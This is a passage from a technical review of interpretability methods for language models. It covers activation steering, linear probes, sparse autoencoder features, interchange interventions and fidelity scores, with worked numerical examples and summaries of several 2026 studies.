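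Steering strength is also ambiguous, because adding a vector can change both the direction and the length of an activation. If the vector and the activation both have length 10 and are at right angles, the activation turns by 45 degrees and its length grows to 14.1. If they are 120 degrees apart, it turns by 60 degrees and its length stays at 10. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) found in seven models that concepts lie mainly in an activation's direction, but that its length still affects how stable steering is. They recommend setting the changes in direction and length separately.

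The effect of an intervention also depends on the choice of prompts. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, steered three models towards saying that they did not know the answer to a factual question. Steering raised the share of wrong answers that became "I don't know" by 18 to 44 percentage points among answers that recurred in at most two of five further samples, but by only 2 to 5 points among those that recurred in at least four. Random vectors also changed the unstable answers more than the stable ones. An average effect near zero may therefore mean that the answers to most of the test prompts were hard to change.

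Searching for the right place takes many runs, so Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, trained a model with only 3 million parameters to play an arithmetic game. The player combines some of six numbers to reach a target and can go back when a path fails. With 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, the player can still win after 10 × 50 = 500, by subtracting 75, but 6 × 75 = 450 leads to a dead end. Near the end of the model's working, linear probes scored a successful attempt higher than a failed one about 94 per cent of the time.

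Nwadike and colleagues then steered with probe directions, mean differences and vectors trained to make correct answers more likely. They varied the layer, component, token, strength and sign, but found no consistent improvement. In one test on 256 problems, the mean difference corrected five wrong answers and made four correct ones wrong, while the trained vector corrected five and made three wrong. A test of this size could miss a gain of a percentage point or two. The edits did change the length of the reasoning and how often it backtracked, so they affected the later layers.

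Nwadike and colleagues suggest that correctness may have a nonlinear representation. A simpler possibility is that correctness results from the model's choices and is not something the model can set. No fixed vector can specify which two numbers to combine, because the right pair differs between problems. A nonlinear representation of correctness would not remove this difficulty. Transferring the chosen operation from one problem to another would better test whether the search can be controlled at all.

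### Why a good detector can be a poor control

Better detection does not guarantee better steering, even for ordinary concepts. In AXBENCH, using labelled data to choose SAE features greatly improved detection but not steering.

The best direction for detecting a concept can be less effective for steering, as an example with two coordinates shows. The first coordinate is 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent, plus some noise, and the second contains only the same noise. The average difference between texts with and without the concept is (2, 0). The best detector is (1, −1), because subtracting the second coordinate from the first cancels the noise. But adding (1, −1) to an activation also lowers the second coordinate, which a real change of concept would not do. If later layers respond only to the first coordinate, an edit along (1, −1) has 71 per cent of the effect of an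 equally long edit along (2, 0).

Sadeghi and Becker compared a whole family of directions between these two extremes:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference in means, Σ describes how activations vary within each group, and I is the identity matrix. In the example, with a noise variance of 1, w_λ is proportional to (1 + λ, −1). A λ close to 0 gives the best detector. As λ increases, the direction of w_λ approaches that of the difference in means, with λ = 1 giving (2, −1) and λ = 9 giving (10, −1).

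The experiments covered truthfulness and sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They compared effects at an equal change in the models' predictions on neutral text, so that a direction could not score better just by disturbing the model more. Detection worked best with λ at about one to three times the average variance within groups, while steering worked best at 10 to 316 times that variance, where the direction is much closer to the difference in means. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was at least as close to the difference in means as the best direction for detection.

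How much steering effect was lost by using a detector's direction depended on the concept. For truthfulness, the direction with λ equal to the average variance had only 21 to 64 per cent of the steering effect of the difference in means. For sentiment, the best detector steered about as well as the difference in means. Sadeghi and Becker therefore advise against reusing a probe for steering without testing it, but they do not conclude that probes cannot steer.

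In the experiments by Galeone and colleagues, even the difference in means failed. A probe in Gemma 2 2B perfectly separated questions about real places from questions about invented ones such as "Norlandia", but the model usually made up an answer anyway. Adding the difference in means between the two kinds of question made it refuse less often. That vector represents a difference between questions, and the model may not use this difference to decide whether to refuse.

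Galeone and colleagues also built a detection direction from words that open cautious replies and a refusal direction from words such as "cannot". The cosine between them was 0.12 (an angle of about 83 degrees). Across four models it ranged from 0.12 to 0.20, compared with about 0.02 for random directions. The word lists for both directions favour "I" over "The", which may explain some of the small similarity.

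Steering with the detection direction, rotated 15 degrees towards the refusal direction, raised refusals from 40 per cent without steering to 73 per cent for obviously invented names, and from 13 to 60 per cent for subtler inventions. The model mistakenly refused only 1 of 55 real questions. It is unclear how much the rotation contributed, because the unrotated direction had already reduced made-up answers from about 70 to 40 per cent on another set of questions.

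Galeone and colleagues found that the angle between a detection direction and a steering direction does not predict whether steering will work, so researchers have to add the steering direction and observe the effect. When they built the two directions independently, the cosine was close to chance even for JSON formatting, which is easy to control. Two excellent detectors of invented entities also had a cosine of only 0.11 with each other, so there is no single detection direction from which to measure the angle.

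### SAE features that match a known direction but do nothing

An SAE feature can fail even if its decoder points in exactly the right direction, because a separate encoder determines when the feature is active. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (July 2026), Bal audited SAEs on a small artificial network that had to compress 32 known variables into 8 dimensions. The network kept 22 of them. Bal counted a variable as recovered if some decoder direction had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it, and then removed and amplified the matching feature.

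In a poorly trained SAE, 17 of the 22 matched features were never active when their variable was present, so removing them had no effect. In a well-trained SAE, this was true of 2 of the 22. Most of the failures in the poorly trained SAE occurred because it keeps only the most active features for each input, and other features were more active than the matching one.

A different cause of failure persists in good SAEs. Networks can store two variables on one line, with A along (1, 0) and B along (−1, 0). A dictionary feature with the decoder direction (1, 0) matches both perfectly if the sign is ignored. The feature is active only for A, so removing it from a text with B changes nothing, but subtracting its decoder direction from the activation increases B. Bal found five such pairs. Testing only by removal would miss that the feature can control B, and testing only by steering would wrongly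 suggest that it can monitor B.

These proportions come from an artificial network, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is in language models. When Bal checked a published SAE for GPT-2 Small against 83 concepts, only 7 concepts had a matching feature, and 1 of those features was inert. The audit is a good reason to test encoders and decoders separately, and the distinction between input and output features also supports doing so.

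### The test of supposed reasoning features

A feature can also have the wrong label. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examines features that are more active on worked reasoning than on ordinary web text. Such features might represent reasoning, or they might detect words that often accompany it, such as "wait" and "therefore".

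Sparsity makes the second possibility more likely. In a simple case, a common sparsity penalty makes an SAE subtract a fixed amount from every feature value and set any value smaller than that amount to zero. Suppose the amount is 0.5, a typical word contributes 3 along one direction, and the reasoning contributes 0.3 along each of 100 directions. Both contributions have length 3, but the SAE keeps 2.5 of the word's contribution and none of the reasoning's.

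To test the labels, Ma and colleagues inserted a few of each feature's most activating words into text without reasoning. This raised the activity of 45 to 90 per cent of the features, depending on the model, layer and dataset, although some of the increases were small. A language model then looked for counterexamples to 248 of the remaining features by writing non-reasoning text that activated them and paraphrasing reasoning in ways that left them inactive. None of the 248 met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature, although a feature can fail these strict criteria and still be related to reasoning on most inputs.

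Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma 3 12B with the three features that best separated reasoning from other text at layer 22. The table shows accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

| Test | No steering | Feature 1053 | Feature 0 | Feature 578 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 26.7 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 26.7 |
| GPQA | 37.9 | 13.6 | 20.2 | 33.3 |

Steering left accuracy unchanged in one case and lowered it in the other five. Ma and colleagues do not treat this as decisive evidence against the reasoning label, although it looks strong. Amplifying a feature that only detects "wait" could make the model write "wait" more often, which could change the style and length of its working. Earlier research had improved results on such tests by simply inserting words. Better accuracy would therefore not have confirmed that a feature represents reasoning.

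The lower accuracy does not refute the label either. The experiment used only one strength, twice the feature's highest value on the reasoning texts, which may have been too high. The steered model scored 13.6 per cent on GPQA, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer. The word insertions and paraphrases are better evidence about the label because they test what activates the feature without damaging the model. They do not rule out that the model represents reasoning across many features.

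A direction can also be mislabeled because the data used to find it came from a single source. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to distinguish correct from incorrect answers in 11 models. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the probes scored 0.80 to 0.97 on questions from the same dataset but only 0.39 to 0.66 on other datasets. Training on several datasets raised the scores on other datasets to between 0.73 and 0.91 in instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters. A researcher should check that a "correctness" direction detects correctness on other datasets before concluding that it cannot control correctness.

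### Redundant copies, nonlinear codes and false abstractions

If a later layer adds 10 to a sum whenever either of two copies of the carry is 1, clearing one copy leaves the answer at 91, while clearing both changes it to 81. Clearing both also disturbs the model more, so the result should be compared with clearing one copy and making a random change of the same size at the other site. Such redundancy would explain why Qwen kept writing Chinese when Srivastav removed the language component at single early and middle layers, although adding to that component at some layers could change the language. Removing it at several layers together would test this.

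For a nonlinear code, such as weekdays arranged in a circle, the researcher can replace the single vector with one for each day. If these vectors work on new sentences, the shape of the code was the problem. If they also fail, another explanation is more likely.

The best evidence that an abstraction is false is a successful intervention based on a rival abstraction. For example, a model might add by carrying, or it might work out the last digit exactly and estimate the size of the sum separately. If the base problem is 27 + 64 = 91 and the source problem is 38 + 25 = 63, both have a carry of 1, so transferring the carry should leave the answer at 91. Under the rival account, transferring the estimated size while keeping the last digit should give 61. If a researcher could reliably produce 61 this way, the model would have an intermediate quantity that the carry program lacks.

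Without a successful rival, the weight of a null result depends on how often the search finds variables that do exist. Suppose that, before the search, the variable has a 50 per cent chance of existing, and that the search reports a nonexistent variable 5 per cent of the time. If it finds real variables 60 per cent of the time, a null result lowers the probability that the variable exists to about 30 per cent. If it finds them 95 per cent of the time, the probability falls to 5 per cent. Running the same search on a variable known to exist gives some idea of this success rate. DAS found the option position in Gemma 2 2B, so its failure with the carry was not due to a general inability to find variables in that model.

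### What each kind of evidence licenses

Probes, steering and removal test different claims, and much confusion comes from using the result of one as evidence for a claim that another tests. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort interpretability claims using computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder". The lowest rung covers association, such as whether an activation predicts refusal. The middle rung covers intervention, such as whether changing the activation changes how often the model refuses. The top rung covers counterfactuals, such as whether a particular harmful reply would have been a refusal if the activation had been different.

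On this view, a successful probe shows that refusal can be predicted from an activation, and successful steering shows that a vector can be used to control refusal under the conditions tested. Neither result establishes that the model's refusals normally depend on that vector. The vector could combine several concepts, or act through a route that the model does not otherwise use, as in the spurious successes described earlier. For the stronger claim, Joshi and colleagues ask for evidence that the control transfers to other data, affects a limited part of the model and combines properly with its other computations.

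A review of 186 claims in 50 papers found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. The count depends on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes", so it measures ambiguous wording more than false results. Claims about failed interventions should also stay within the evidence. A failed steering vector shows that this vector doesn't control the behavior at the tested settings, but it leaves the evidence from the probe intact.

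Testing whether a direction is necessary takes more than steering. Cho and colleagues use steering to test whether a correctness direction has an effect, removal to test whether it is necessary, and DAS to limit the number of dimensions involved. Steering changed the rate of false answers by 9.1 percentage points in Qwen2 7B, and removal reduced the probe's detection of correct answers to chance. This loss of detection shows that the probe depends on the removed information, but removal would have to change the model's own answers to show that the model does too.

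### Why a fidelity score holds only for the interventions sampled

Even a well-designed interchange test gives an average over a particular set of interventions. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, makes this explicit by defining fidelity as

F = 1 − E[Z]

where Z is 1 if the network and the abstraction give different answers after an intervention and 0 if they agree. E is the average over a stated population of inputs and interventions. Changing the population changes the quantity being measured.

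In one experiment, the abstraction kept 256 of the 512 units in a layer of a network that recognises handwritten digits. When each kept unit was swapped with a probability of 0.1, about 26 units changed at a time and fidelity was 0.990. When the probability was 0.5, about 128 changed and the same abstraction's fidelity fell to 0.689. A test that used the two settings equally often would have given an average of about 0.84, which is not the fidelity at either setting.

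The carry is a more extreme example. If the base and source have the same carry in 90 per cent of pairs, the program predicts an unchanged answer for those pairs. An edit that does nothing would then have an interchange intervention accuracy of 90 per cent. The same edit would score 50 per cent if half of the pairs had different carries.

Asiaee also provides confidence intervals for fidelity scores. If the number of tests, n, is fixed in advance, a 95 per cent interval extends √(log(40) / (2n)) on either side of the score, or about 0.043 for 1,000 tests. Researchers who check the results repeatedly and stop when they look good need a wider interval. Those who search for failures can still estimate the original average by giving less weight to the interventions they oversampled. These methods make the estimate more trustworthy, but they cannot establish that the chosen abstraction captures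 the network's causal structure.

### Predicting behaviour without controlling it

An abstraction that controls a model poorly can still help predict when the model will make mistakes. Huang, Tao and colleagues tested this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), on tasks that included symbol manipulation, knowledge retrieval and instruction following. One of their methods, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the key causal variables are present as expected when the model processes an input. The other, value probing, makes predictions from the values of those variables.

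Both methods predicted the correctness of answers well on familiar kinds of input. On unfamiliar kinds, they did better than methods that ignored the causal role of the features they used. Interventions are therefore useful even when a prompt controls the model better, because they can identify which of the many detectable quantities are worth monitoring. In a multiple-choice task, for example, a developer could check whether the option-position variable still works as expected on a new kind of question, and treat the answer with more caution if it does not. Good predictions do not prove that the abstraction is complete, but they are a practical benefit that steering scores do not measure.

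### Combining the results

The table below combines three tests. An intervention works if it changes the target as predicted, and it is specific if it changes nothing that should stay the same according to the abstraction. The edited part is necessary if removing it harms the model's ordinary performance on the task more than removing a random part of the same size. Each conclusion applies only to the inputs, strengths and interventions tested.

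| Target changes as predicted? | Specific? | Necessary? | Conclusion supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Good evidence that the model uses the variable here, provided that checks for spurious pathways also succeed |
| Yes | Yes | No | A usable handle; the model may have another copy of the variable or may not normally use this route |
| Yes | No | Yes | The model uses this part, but it may combine several variables |
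| Yes | No | No | A broad influence on behaviour, with little support for the named variable |
| No | Yes | Yes | The task depends on this part, but the direction, strength or assumed code is probably wrong |
| No | No | Yes | The part matters to the task, but its label or the proposed program is doubtful |
| No | Yes | No | No handle found here; evidence against the abstraction only if the search usually finds real variables and other sites also fail |
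| No | No | No | The edit affects something else, so the label is probably wrong or the edit too strong |
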